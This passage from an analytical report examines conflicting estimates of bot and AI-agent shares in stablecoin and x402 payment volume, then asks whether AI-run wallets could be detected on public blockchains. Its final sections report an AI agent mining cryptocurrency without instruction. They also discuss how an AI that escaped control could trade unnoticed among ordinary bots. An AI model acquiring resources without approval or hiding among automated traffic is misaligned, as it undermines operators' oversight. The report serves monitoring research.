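Further totals appear in Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which uses Artemis's data; FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), which cites the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis; and Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026), which cites the crypto trading firm Keyrock.

| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value |
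|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | x402 to 21 April 2026, without identified wash trades and tests | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Keyrock, in Fortune | Agent payments over a year | Not given | $73 million |
| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
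| Chainalysis, in FintecDaily | x402 on several chains to September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million |

Visa's filter probably keeps many payments that Ling and colleagues would call internal. They left only 20.5 million unattributed payments on Base, and their rougher count for Solana found 49.5 million payments of every kind. The combined 70 million is far below Visa's 109.6 million, and most of the difference would have had to come from Polygon. Visa also describes the average x402 payment as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give an average of about 14 cents, though the median may well be a fraction of a cent. By August, the adjusted total had reached $19 million, and about 4,000 wallets accounted for 90 percent of it, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*.

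Chainalysis seems to define x402 payments more narrowly than Ling and colleagues. Its total for Base at the end of September, reported by Ishtiaque (2026) in *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, was only 1.8 million higher than Ling and colleagues' total as of 23 June. Yet Bitquery counted 9.7 million signed USDC payments on Base in August alone, most for less than a cent.

Figures for a single month vary even more. In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine compares three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million from the protocol's own website, about $3 million from Allium, and $1.6 million from Artemis after it removed wash trades. The website may have been showing an old total, since self-payments in November 2025 alone were worth about $23 million.

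Old totals would also explain why Vaughn's *The x402 Foundation Has 17 Premier Members and 75 Million Transactions* reports 75.41 million transactions for the 30 days before the foundation began work in 2026. Base averaged about 145,500 settlements a day in the first half of that year, or 4.4 million in 30 days. It last came close to 75 million in November 2025, with 64.3 million.

Some data providers nevertheless treat the use of the protocol as proof of what a payment was for. According to its documentation, Dune's *Agentic payments* data set classes these payments as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence, because they carry an x402 or similar label. Such a label can show which protocol was used, but it doesn't prove that the payer bought anything.

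### How much comes from AI

Hodge made the most direct attempt to separate AI agents from other software. He first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the $52.7 million to $25.6 million. He then applied two tests to the remaining payments.

The looser test counted a payer as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required activity over several months and either a listing in a public registry of AI agents or payments to more than one seller. The tests attributed between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of the remaining value to agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million.

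Both tests assume that an agent shops around while a script keeps paying the same price. Hodge acknowledges that this may miss agents with a single task, and real agents often pay a fixed price per request. Varied prices aren't good evidence of AI either. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments at 183,820 different prices, all to the same address, in 52 days. The wallet could belong to an AI agent buying from a service that charges by usage, or to a script that picks random amounts. Hodge's range is therefore a rough guess about AI, and the true figure could fall outside it.

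### The reply from x402's backers

Backers of x402 had answered similar criticism before Ling and colleagues published. In March 2026, Reynolds reported in *Coinbase-backed AI payments protocol wants to fix micropayment* that Artemis estimated about half of x402 transactions were artificial. Erik Reppel, the Coinbase engineer who founded x402, replied that nobody controls an open standard, so "people will experiment with the system in sometimes unintended ways." According to an article on CryptoRank, some of the volume also comes from developers testing their products.

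Testing a payment system is legitimate, but test payments aren't sales, so the number of payments can't show how many customers there are if anyone can experiment freely. Artemis expected the artificial share to fall as developers moved from testing to serving real users. That had not clearly happened by August, when two repetitive streams, the wallet on Base and a cycle of one-cent payments on Polygon, made up 83 percent of the payments that Bitquery attributed to agents.

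## Why the estimates differ

Arbitrage bots used about half of the gas on Base in early 2025, and most x402 payments there later that year stayed within one group of linked addresses. Neither finding confirms or contradicts the other, because one is a share of computation and the other a share of payments. Most of the disagreement between the main estimates has a similar explanation. The results below show what share of activity each study put in the category it was looking for, which was not always bots:

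| Estimate | Period and coverage | Share of what | Category | Result | Can outsiders reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, original filter | April 2024; four dollar coins on nine blockchains | Dollars | Busy senders and repeated transfers | 93% | Roughly, since both rules are public |
| Visa, filter as revised since September 2024, from Rolfe | 30 days, reading published September 2026; up to 11 coins | Dollars | Labelled infrastructure, busy unlabelled senders, repeated transfers and possibly exchange flows | 76% | No, the labels are private |
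| Otychenko | 2024; several blockchains | Dollars | Bots | About 70% | No, there is no published test for a bot |
| Batra and colleagues | 2025; over 1,000 coins | Dollars | Bots, likely bots, internal and intermediary transfers | 93% | No, the labels are private |
| Batra and colleagues | As above | Dollars | Payments | 0.6–0.9% | No |
| McKinsey | 2025; volume of up to $35 trillion | Dollars | Payments | 1.1% | No |
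| Schär and colleagues | 2025; three dollar coins on Ethereum | Transactions; transfers | Anything more complicated than a single transfer | 31.6%; 60% | Yes |
| Curtis | January 2025 to June 2026; DEX trades on Solana and Ethereum-compatible chains | Dollars | Addresses that trade like machines | About 65% | No, the cut-offs are unpublished |
| Chen and colleagues | January 2023 to June 2024; Arbitrum | Swaps | High-frequency addresses | 22% | Largely, since the cut-offs are public |
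| Solmaz and colleagues | First quarter of 2025; Base, Optimism, Arbitrum | Gas | Arbitrage bots | 51%, 55%, 7% | Yes, the code and contract list are public |
| Wu and Öz | June 2025 to February 2026; Base | Gas | Arbitrage bots | 22% | Largely, from the published rules |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026; x402 on Base | Payments; dollars | Payments within one address or linked group | 85%; 71% | In part, with a data release promised |

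### Different totals and different blockchains

The unit of measurement can change the result even when the bots, the blockchain and the period stay the same. For the arbitrage bots that Solmaz and colleagues studied on Base, the share of fees was less than half the share of gas. The machines in Curtis's data had nearly the same share of trades as of dollars, but they were far less than 1 percent of addresses.

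Counting addresses can also make a market look broader than it is. The 112 busiest paying addresses account for half of the x402 payments on Base. When Ling and colleagues grouped the addresses by operator, they found that three operators accounted for half of the payments.

All the totals leave out trades on centralised exchanges' own books. Batra and colleagues cite $25 trillion in spot trading and $75 trillion in derivatives trading on these exchanges in the year to November 2025. Together, these exceed the $62 trillion of stablecoin transfers they counted on blockchains. Software must have placed many of the exchange orders, but blockchain data cannot show how many.

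Estimates also depend on the mix of blockchains in the data. Visa's filter removed over 98 percent of stablecoin volume on Solana and Base in December 2024, according to a CEX.IO study reported by crypto.news. If the filter removed 98 percent on those two blockchains and, hypothetically, 60 percent on all others, it would remove 79 percent of the total when Solana and Base supplied half of all volume, but 69.5 percent when they supplied a quarter. A provider that adds a busy, low-fee blockchain to its data can therefore report a higher bot share even if bot activity hasn't changed.

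### Repeated transfers

One transaction can contain several transfers of the same money, and the estimated bot share can depend on when an analyst removes the repeats. Suppose a bot makes an arbitrage trade that leaves three transfers of $1 million, and a person makes a swap that also leaves three. Gross volume is $6 million:

| | Bots removed first | Repeats removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to bots | $3 million (50%) | $1 million (17%) |
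| Attributed to repeated transfers | $2 million (33%) | $4 million (67%) |
| Adjusted volume | $1 million (17%) | $1 million (17%) |

Adjusted volume is the same whether bots or intermediary transfers are removed first, but the bot share is three times as high if bots are removed first. Batra and colleagues list bots as the first reduction and intermediary transfers as the second. If they made the reductions in that order, their bot category includes all the repeated transfers inside bots' own transactions. Otychenko also reported bots separately from internal contract transfers, but didn't say which were removed first.

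### Labels, thresholds, structure and behaviour

The methods can also classify the same activity differently. For example, Visa's thresholds exclude the payroll firm in the invented month described earlier, but Schär and colleagues would count its salaries as 1,200 Simple Transfers, the category they treat as ordinary payments. Crystal's analysis would leave the salaries out because the firm isn't trading on a decentralised exchange.

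McKinsey's method depends partly on the size of the transfer. According to Schär and colleagues, McKinsey looked for payments between businesses of $4,500 to $600,000. That range would exclude a $3,000 invoice payment even if all the other evidence clearly identified it as one, but would not by itself exclude a $50,000 trade.

A category's name also may not show how its volume was classified. According to CoinMarketCap's *Stablecoin Transfers Hit $15.6T in Q3 as Bot Activity Dominates*, most of the volume that CEX.IO attributed to bots in the third quarter of 2025 came from unlabelled addresses above the limits in Visa's filter. Most of this volume was therefore classified by how active the addresses were, without identifying their owners.

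### Where exchange flows go

Providers that filter out nearly the same share of gross volume can still report very different estimates of stablecoin use if they treat transfers to and from centralised exchanges differently. Batra and colleagues kept $1.1 trillion of these transfers in their adjusted volume. Removing them, as Visa now does, would raise the share filtered out by only about two percentage points but would cut adjusted volume by 26 percent.

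Some deposits to exchanges also come from bots. Curtis traced where the busiest trading bots sent their stablecoins and found that about 15% of the value went to deposit addresses at exchanges such as Coinbase and Binance, about half to DEX pools and routers, and another quarter to other automated contracts. A filter that keeps every deposit to a labelled exchange will therefore count some bot transfers as customers' ordinary use.

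### Shared data

The Visa, BCG and CEX.IO figures all use Allium's data and the same limits for busy addresses. Their agreement that most volume is not ordinary use is therefore weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. If Allium failed to label a large exchange, for example, Visa and BCG would probably both remove its customers' withdrawals because the exchange's addresses exceed the limits, and CEX.IO might count them as bot volume. Averaging the figures would not correct the mistake, because all three would be wrong in the same direction.

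McKinsey used data from Artemis, which makes its estimate more independent, but not completely, because Visa names Artemis as one of the four organisations that agreed on the dashboard's filters, along with Allium, Castle Island Ventures and Visa itself. CEX.IO also used Artemis's data. The list of payment companies that Ling and colleagues used to find x402 transactions came partly from Allium, although a second list matched it almost exactly.

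Estimates can differ even when they draw on the same data. The market research firm FXC Intelligence also worked with Allium and estimated that people and businesses sent $135 billion across borders in stablecoins in 2025, excluding wholesale payments. BCG's payment estimate for the same year is about three to four times as high. Both could be right, because BCG also counted domestic payments.

The studies of trading bots also share a data source, Dune. Solmaz and colleagues used its tables and labels to find arbitrage contracts, and Crystal took part of its data from it. If Dune's tables omitted a new exchange, both studies could miss the bots that traded there. Solmaz and colleagues rechecked their list of contracts and removed a few that were popular routers or public tools. They also compared their findings with a separate data set from Entropy Advisors, a partner of the foundation behind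 Arbitrum. That comparison is a useful check, but it does not test the findings against addresses whose owners have said how they use them.

The work of Schär and colleagues is the most independent from these data providers, but they measured complexity, so their result cannot confirm any estimate of the bot share.

### No verified sample

To measure a filter's errors, researchers would need a representative sample of addresses known to be either automated or run by people. None of these studies has one, so none can measure how often its method misclassifies people as bots or bots as people across a whole blockchain.

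The existing checks are narrower. The manual check by Khayam and colleagues suggests that their program rarely labels something else as arbitrage, but it doesn't show how many arbitrages the program missed. Allium's reported error rate for its labels has the same limitation. Zheng and colleagues tested their method only on bots.

*Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain* included people and bots in almost equal numbers, which does not match their proportions on a blockchain. People also had to assign those labels by judgement. The seven people who labelled x402 payers for Ling and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even perfect agreement would not have shown that their labels were right, because all seven could have made the same mistake.

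A simple random sample of addresses would include too few machines to help much. Curtis found that 0.17 percent of trading addresses on Ethereum-compatible chains are machines, and at that rate a sample of 1,000 would contain about two. Researchers studying dollar volume should instead choose addresses in proportion to the money they move. This might be practical because trading is so concentrated. Verifying the 224 machine addresses that Crystal identified on Solana would settle how to classify 58 percent of the volume there, but it would be difficult to get their owners to cooperate.

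Schär and colleagues suggest independent audits, disclosures by exchanges, and surveys of households and firms. Exchanges could be especially helpful because they can often tell whether a customer requested a withdrawal through a website or software, though they know much less about what happens after the coins leave the exchange.

### How known error rates would change an estimate

If researchers had such a sample, they could correct a filter's result. They would need two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of bot activity that the filter correctly flags. The false-positive rate is the share of other activity that it flags by mistake. Then:

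observed share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose that bots send $500 million of the $1 billion that moves on a blockchain in a day. A filter has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent, both measured in dollars. It flags $400 million of the bots' transfers and $50 million of everyone else's, for an observed share of 45 percent. Solving the formula for the true share gives:

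true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here that is (0.45 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 50 percent, which is correct. But an analyst who saw only the 45 percent and had to guess the error rates could reach very different answers:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 50% |
| 95% | 10% | 41% |
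| 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 95% | 30% | 23% |

The direction of the bias also depends on how common bots are. With the first pair of error rates, the filter would overstate a true bot share of 20 percent as 24 percent and understate a true share of 80 percent as 66 percent.

The error rates must use the same unit as the estimate. A filter could classify 99 percent of addresses correctly and still misclassify most of the dollar volume if its few mistakes included the largest traders.

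The error rates must also come from a sample that resembles the activity under study. The published test scores imply that the three models Ling and colleagues trained wrongly flagged between 19 and 27 percent of the payers whom the labellers had judged organic. The models flagged nearly 88 percent of the unattributed payers. If the same error rates applied to that group, the correction formula would give an impossible true share of about 105 percent.

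### Who benefits from a high or low figure

Blockchains and stablecoin issuers benefit from high volume, which makes their products look widely used. Coinbase, for example, runs Base and promotes x402. Gísli Kristjánsson, who wrote the Blockworks article defending stablecoin bots, co-founded Monerium, which issues money on blockchains. Card networks benefit from adjusted figures that make stablecoins look like smaller competitors. Allium and Crystal sell data that separates types of activity, and customers have more reason to buy it if they believe the raw totals are misleading.

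These interests are a reason to check the figures, but they aren't evidence that any figure is wrong. Kristjánsson was right that a program can carry out a payment a customer has authorised, whatever Monerium stood to gain from the argument. Visa's interests don't easily explain the changes to its filter either. The September 2024 revision roughly tripled adjusted volume, which a card network worried about competition would be unlikely to want. Castle Island Ventures, which invests in blockchain companies and helped with the revision, had more to gain from it. But the revision also corrected the exclusion of busy addresses that Allium knew to be legitimate. Visa later excluded exchange flows, which reduced adjusted volume.

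Evidence that an estimate is wrong has to come from its figures or method. For example, the gap between exchange deposits and withdrawals in BCG's adjusted data would suggest a problem with the filter even if BCG had no commercial interest.

The interests of whoever produces an estimate matter most when outsiders can't check the choices behind it. Readers can look up each contract on the list of arbitrage bots that Solmaz and colleagues published, but if they doubt Allium's labels or Crystal's cut-offs, they have to rely on the companies that sell them.

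## How an AI-run wallet would compare with existing automation

An AI-run wallet is an address for which an AI system, not a person or a fixed script, decides the transactions. Most such wallets presumably act with their operators' approval, but safety researchers worry about a system that acquires or spends money without it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions a similar case, in which an AI agent at Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency although nobody had told it to. The researchers developing the agent discovered the mining themselves. An outsider with only the public ledger would have more trouble spotting such an agent, because bots already do most of the high-volume trading there.

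### Size compared with other activity

x402 payments are the best-measured activity attributed to AI agents, although most of them stayed within linked groups of addresses and an ordinary script could have made any of them. Ling and colleagues counted $44.1 million on Base over 280 days, or about $158,000 a day. Gross stablecoin volume in Rolfe's September 2026 reading was $4.6 trillion over 30 days, or about $153 billion a day. The daily value of x402 payments was therefore about one millionth of gross stablecoin volume.

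*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in the 30 days to early August 2026, but they were worth only $639,049 in total. For comparison, Curtis found about 300 million stablecoin trades below $1,000 on DEXs in the first 25 days of June, or 12 million a day.

| Measure | x402 on Base | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars per day | $21,302 | $153 billion of stablecoin transfers | 1 to 7.2 million |
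| Payments per day | 388,051 | 12 million small DEX trades | 1 to 31 |
| Addresses per month | 16,892 buyers | 4.3 million DEX traders | 1 to 255 |

These ratios compare sizes and aren't shares of a single total, because payments and trades are different things and the address count covers only Ethereum-compatible chains. But the differences between the rows are far too large for that to matter much. x402 is too small to notice in dollar volume but hard to miss in a count of small transactions on Base. The daily number of x402 payments is more than half the number of stablecoin transfers that Schär and colleagues found on Ethereum on an average day in 2025.

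A large number of payments is still poor evidence of many AI agents. Bitquery found a single wallet that made 13.2 million payments in 52 days, an average of about 254,000 a day, equal to two thirds of the daily total in the table.

A single AI system could also have a very small budget. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a report on detecting AI systems outside human control, estimates that a very active agent might generate 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) a day, at a cost of about $75. If the agent paid for this in stablecoins, its spending would be about one two-billionth of gross daily volume.

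### How large a new group would have to be

AI-run wallets would be detectable in total volume only if they changed it by more than it already varies. Adjusted volume on Visa's dashboard rose 63 percent from May to June 2026, to a record $1.79 trillion, which implies an increase of about $690 billion in one month.

To add 5 percent to May's total, a new group of AI-run wallets would have to move $55 billion a month, or $1.8 billion a day. That is more than 11,000 times the average daily value of x402 payments in the study by Ling and colleagues. If each wallet spent $75 a day, the group would need about 24 million wallets. The added volume would still be less than a tenth of the increase from May to June.

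A lasting increase is easier to detect than a brief one, because random ups and downs tend to cancel out over many months. But Visa's changes to its filter have also had lasting effects, some much larger than 5 percent. The busiest AI-run wallets might not be counted in adjusted volume, since the filter's activity thresholds apply regardless of who controls an address. They would instead add to the removed volume, which was about $3.5 trillion in Rolfe's reading.

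The machine share of DEX trading is a narrower measure, so a smaller group could change it. In Curtis's data, stablecoin trading on DEXs had fallen below $200 billion a month by June 2026, and machines accounted for about 65 percent of it on average. If the total is $200 billion and the machines' part is $130 billion, new automated trading of *x* billion dollars changes their share to:

machine share = (130 + *x*) ÷ (200 + *x*)

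| New automated trading per month | Machine share |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| $1 billion | 65.2% |
| $13 billion | 67.1% |
| $33 billion | 70% |
| $267 billion | 85% |

A newcomer as large as Wintermute, which trades just over $13 billion a month on Ethereum-compatible chains, would raise the machine share by only about two percentage points. The share dipped by about 20 points in June 2025, and a rise of that size would require $267 billion of new automated trading a month, more than the whole market handles now.

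The count of very busy addresses is more sensitive, because an address counts the same whether it trades thousands of dollars or billions. A thousand new busy addresses would raise the June 2026 count of 7,200 by 14 percent. But the count had already fallen by about 4,800 from its peak, so an extra thousand would not stand out either.

None of these series would change if an AI system took over a trading bot's address and kept trading at the same pace, because the trades were already automated. A rise in automation is therefore not a reliable measure of how much AI is involved.

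### Searching address by address

Examining individual addresses avoids the problem of fluctuating totals, but even an accurate detector wrongly flags many addresses when it searches millions of them for something rare.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 4.3 million addresses that traded stablecoins on DEXs in June 2026 were AI-run, and that 50 of the 7,200 busiest addresses were AI-run. Suppose also that a detector flags 90 percent of AI-run addresses and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The totals of 4.3 million and 7,200 come from Curtis, and the other four figures are invented.

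| | All trading addresses | Busiest addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 4,300,000 | 7,200 |
| AI-run (invented) | 1,000 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 45 |
| Wrongly flagged | 42,990 | about 72 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 2% | 39% |

The detector is equally accurate in both searches. In the full search, though, it wrongly flags 1 percent of the nearly 4.3 million addresses that are not AI-run, which is about 43,000 false flags compared with 900 correct ones. AI-run addresses are about 30 times as common among the busiest addresses, so a flag there is much more likely to be correct.

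If checking each flag took one working day (another invented figure), one person would need about half a year to check the 117 flags among the busiest addresses and about 175 years to check the 43,890 from the full search.

However, if the 50 AI-run addresses in the smaller search are among the 1,000 in the larger group, the smaller search misses the other 950. It suits an investigator mainly worried about large sums, because the busiest addresses move 63 percent of the volume, but it is less suitable for finding a system that needs only $75 a day.

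#### How much depends on the invented numbers

The number of AI-run wallets in this calculation is a guess, and a different guess can change the result greatly. If 10,000 of the 4.3 million addresses were AI-run, 17 percent of the flags would be correct instead of 2 percent. If only five of the 7,200 busiest addresses were AI-run, the share of correct flags in that group would fall from 39 percent to about 6 percent.

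This detector's correct flags outnumber its false ones only if more than about 1.1 percent of the addresses it searches are AI-run. That is roughly 47,000 addresses if it searches all trading addresses, or 79 if it searches only the busiest. Narrowing the search helps only if AI-run wallets are more common among the busiest addresses, and nobody has shown that they are.

AI-run wallets may be much less active than the busiest DEX addresses. A public registry for AI agents lists more than 386,000 identities. Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets connected to identities that offered tools to other agents, and 445 had sent at least one successful transaction between January and the start of August 2026. These active wallets averaged about 28 transactions a month, whereas the busiest DEX addresses make more than 2,000 trades. If typical AI-run wallets resemble this sample, most of them belong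 to the large group of less active addresses, where most bot flags are false.

But the sample is weak evidence about AI, because registering an identity doesn't prove that an AI system controls the wallet. When the registry listed no separate wallet for an agent, Jin and colleagues used its owner's address, so people may have made some of the transactions.

Other attempts to find confirmed examples have had similar trouble. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers the first 10,000 agents in the Ethereum registry but could retrieve structured descriptions for only 72. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed more than 1,900 crypto projects with an AI tag and concluded that most agents do not execute trades on their own. It also found that it is hard to distinguish autonomous trading from trading that a person approves using public blockchain data alone.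 Without confirmed examples, nobody can check whether a detector catches 90 percent of AI-run wallets.

#### Whether such a detector is realistic

The assumed error rates are probably optimistic. A detector that correctly classified only 83 percent of AI-run addresses and 83 percent of the others, in line with the best classifier in *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, would correctly flag 830 addresses and wrongly flag about 731,000 in the full search. Among the busiest addresses, it would correctly flag about 42 and wrongly flag about 1,200.

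That classifier also only had to tell bots from other accounts, which is probably easier than telling AI-run wallets from wallets run by simple scripts. The study defines a bot as an account that has sent at least one transaction without human oversight, so both kinds of wallet count as bots. The classifier relied most on the timing, frequency and gas settings of transactions, which may not differ between the two.

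The share of bots also depends on which addresses are counted. The study's researchers labelled every account that sent a transaction in two Ethereum blocks from September 2022, and just over half were bots. Bots are much rarer in Curtis's list of everyone who traded during a month. A busy account is far more likely than an occasional user to appear in any given block, so a sample of current transactions has a much higher share of bots than a list of all users.

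Researchers have made more progress at detecting AI agents on websites. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested several detectors for telling people from bots. Two of the more sophisticated ones misclassified 35 and 39 percent of AI agents as people. Another caught every agent, but it relied on incidental clues such as the absence of scrolling. Blockchains don't record scrolling or mouse movements, so that approach may not work as well on wallets. The failures are another reason not to assume that a detector built for older bots would catch 90 percent of AI-run wallets.

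### Whether automation is a useful warning sign

Automation may be too common to serve as a warning sign. Marino and Juels argue that if an AI system had escaped human control and traded routinely to acquire resources, its trades might not stand out from other blockchain activity. Ling and colleagues ran into a similar problem with x402, where real customers can also be programs.

Bollinger and colleagues include cryptocurrency activity "inconsistent with known human patterns" among the possible signs of an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. On DEXs, that description fits thousands of addresses every month. The researchers also rate continuous activity at a non-human pace as having low detection value, and say that agents' financial signals are hard to distinguish from normal automated traffic. One software engineer they interviewed thought it futile to look for technical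 differences between agents and people, and recommended monitoring for harmful behaviour in the same way whether a person or an AI was responsible.

Detecting AI control would also not show whether the operator had approved of it, because the ledger contains a valid signature either way and no record of what the operator wanted. Suppose one of the 1,000 hypothetical AI-run wallets was acting without approval. A perfect detector of AI control would flag it along with the 999 authorised wallets. The imperfect detector would flag nearly 44,000 wallets and might still miss the unauthorised one.

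The argument for looking anyway is that investigators can learn much more about a suspicious address once they have found it. Trading is concentrated enough for them to examine the largest participants one by one, and the full history of each address is public. Ling and colleagues attributed 68 percent of x402 payments on Base to a few large operators, mostly by tracing who had funded the wallets and then matching the receiving addresses to services that advertised them. They also found that nine of the addresses relaying payments had almost identical shares, between 3.24 and 3.26 percent each, and concluded that one company was dividing its traffic evenly among them. Grouping addresses in this way leaves far fewer separate cases to investigate.

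Money also passes through exchanges, which regulators often require to verify who their customers are. Exchanges receive about 15 percent of the value leaving the busiest bots in Curtis's data. Ling and colleagues found that the first funding of the three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times came from two exchanges, Binance and Gate. An investigator with the legal power to request an exchange's records could therefore learn who owned the account that sent or received the money. Marino and Juels note that some stablecoin issuers can freeze coins, so the issuer might also be able to stop the money from moving.

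The 15 percent is a share of dollars, so it does not measure how many of the busiest addresses ever send money to an exchange, let alone how many smaller ones do. An exchange knows who opened an account but not necessarily who or what decided each transaction, but it could ask the account holder whether they had authorised the activity.

Automated activity alone is useless as a warning sign of an AI-run wallet, because every trading bot shows it too. The ledger can still help someone who has another reason for suspicion. If an AI company discovered that one of its systems had used an unauthorised wallet, for example, investigators could start from that address instead of searching 4.3 million others.

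#### Evidence from outside the blockchain

AI providers' records avoid part of the base-rate problem, because a company that runs AI models for customers already knows that their requests involve AI and doesn't have to distinguish them from ordinary scripts. Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to these providers one of the most promising places to look, although they acknowledge that much of the data is private. They also say the financial traces of autonomous agents still need dedicated research.

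Researchers can also start by counting the software tools that let AI agents make payments. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked public servers that give AI agents access to outside services, and found that the number able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This count measures the available tools, not how much money agents spend or whether anyone approved the spending. But it can reveal a new kind of activity while the sums are still far too small to affect stablecoin volume, and a researcher could inspect all 1,578 servers.

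Combining different kinds of evidence can reduce false flags. Suppose investigators required a second test with the same invented error rates, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. In the search of all trading addresses, both tests would flag 810 AI-run wallets and about 430 others, so 65 percent of the remaining flags would be correct instead of 2 percent. Two tests based on trading patterns would not achieve this, because they would probably flag the same ordinary arbitrage bots by mistake. A provider's record of AI use would be a better second test if investigators could link it to the wallet.
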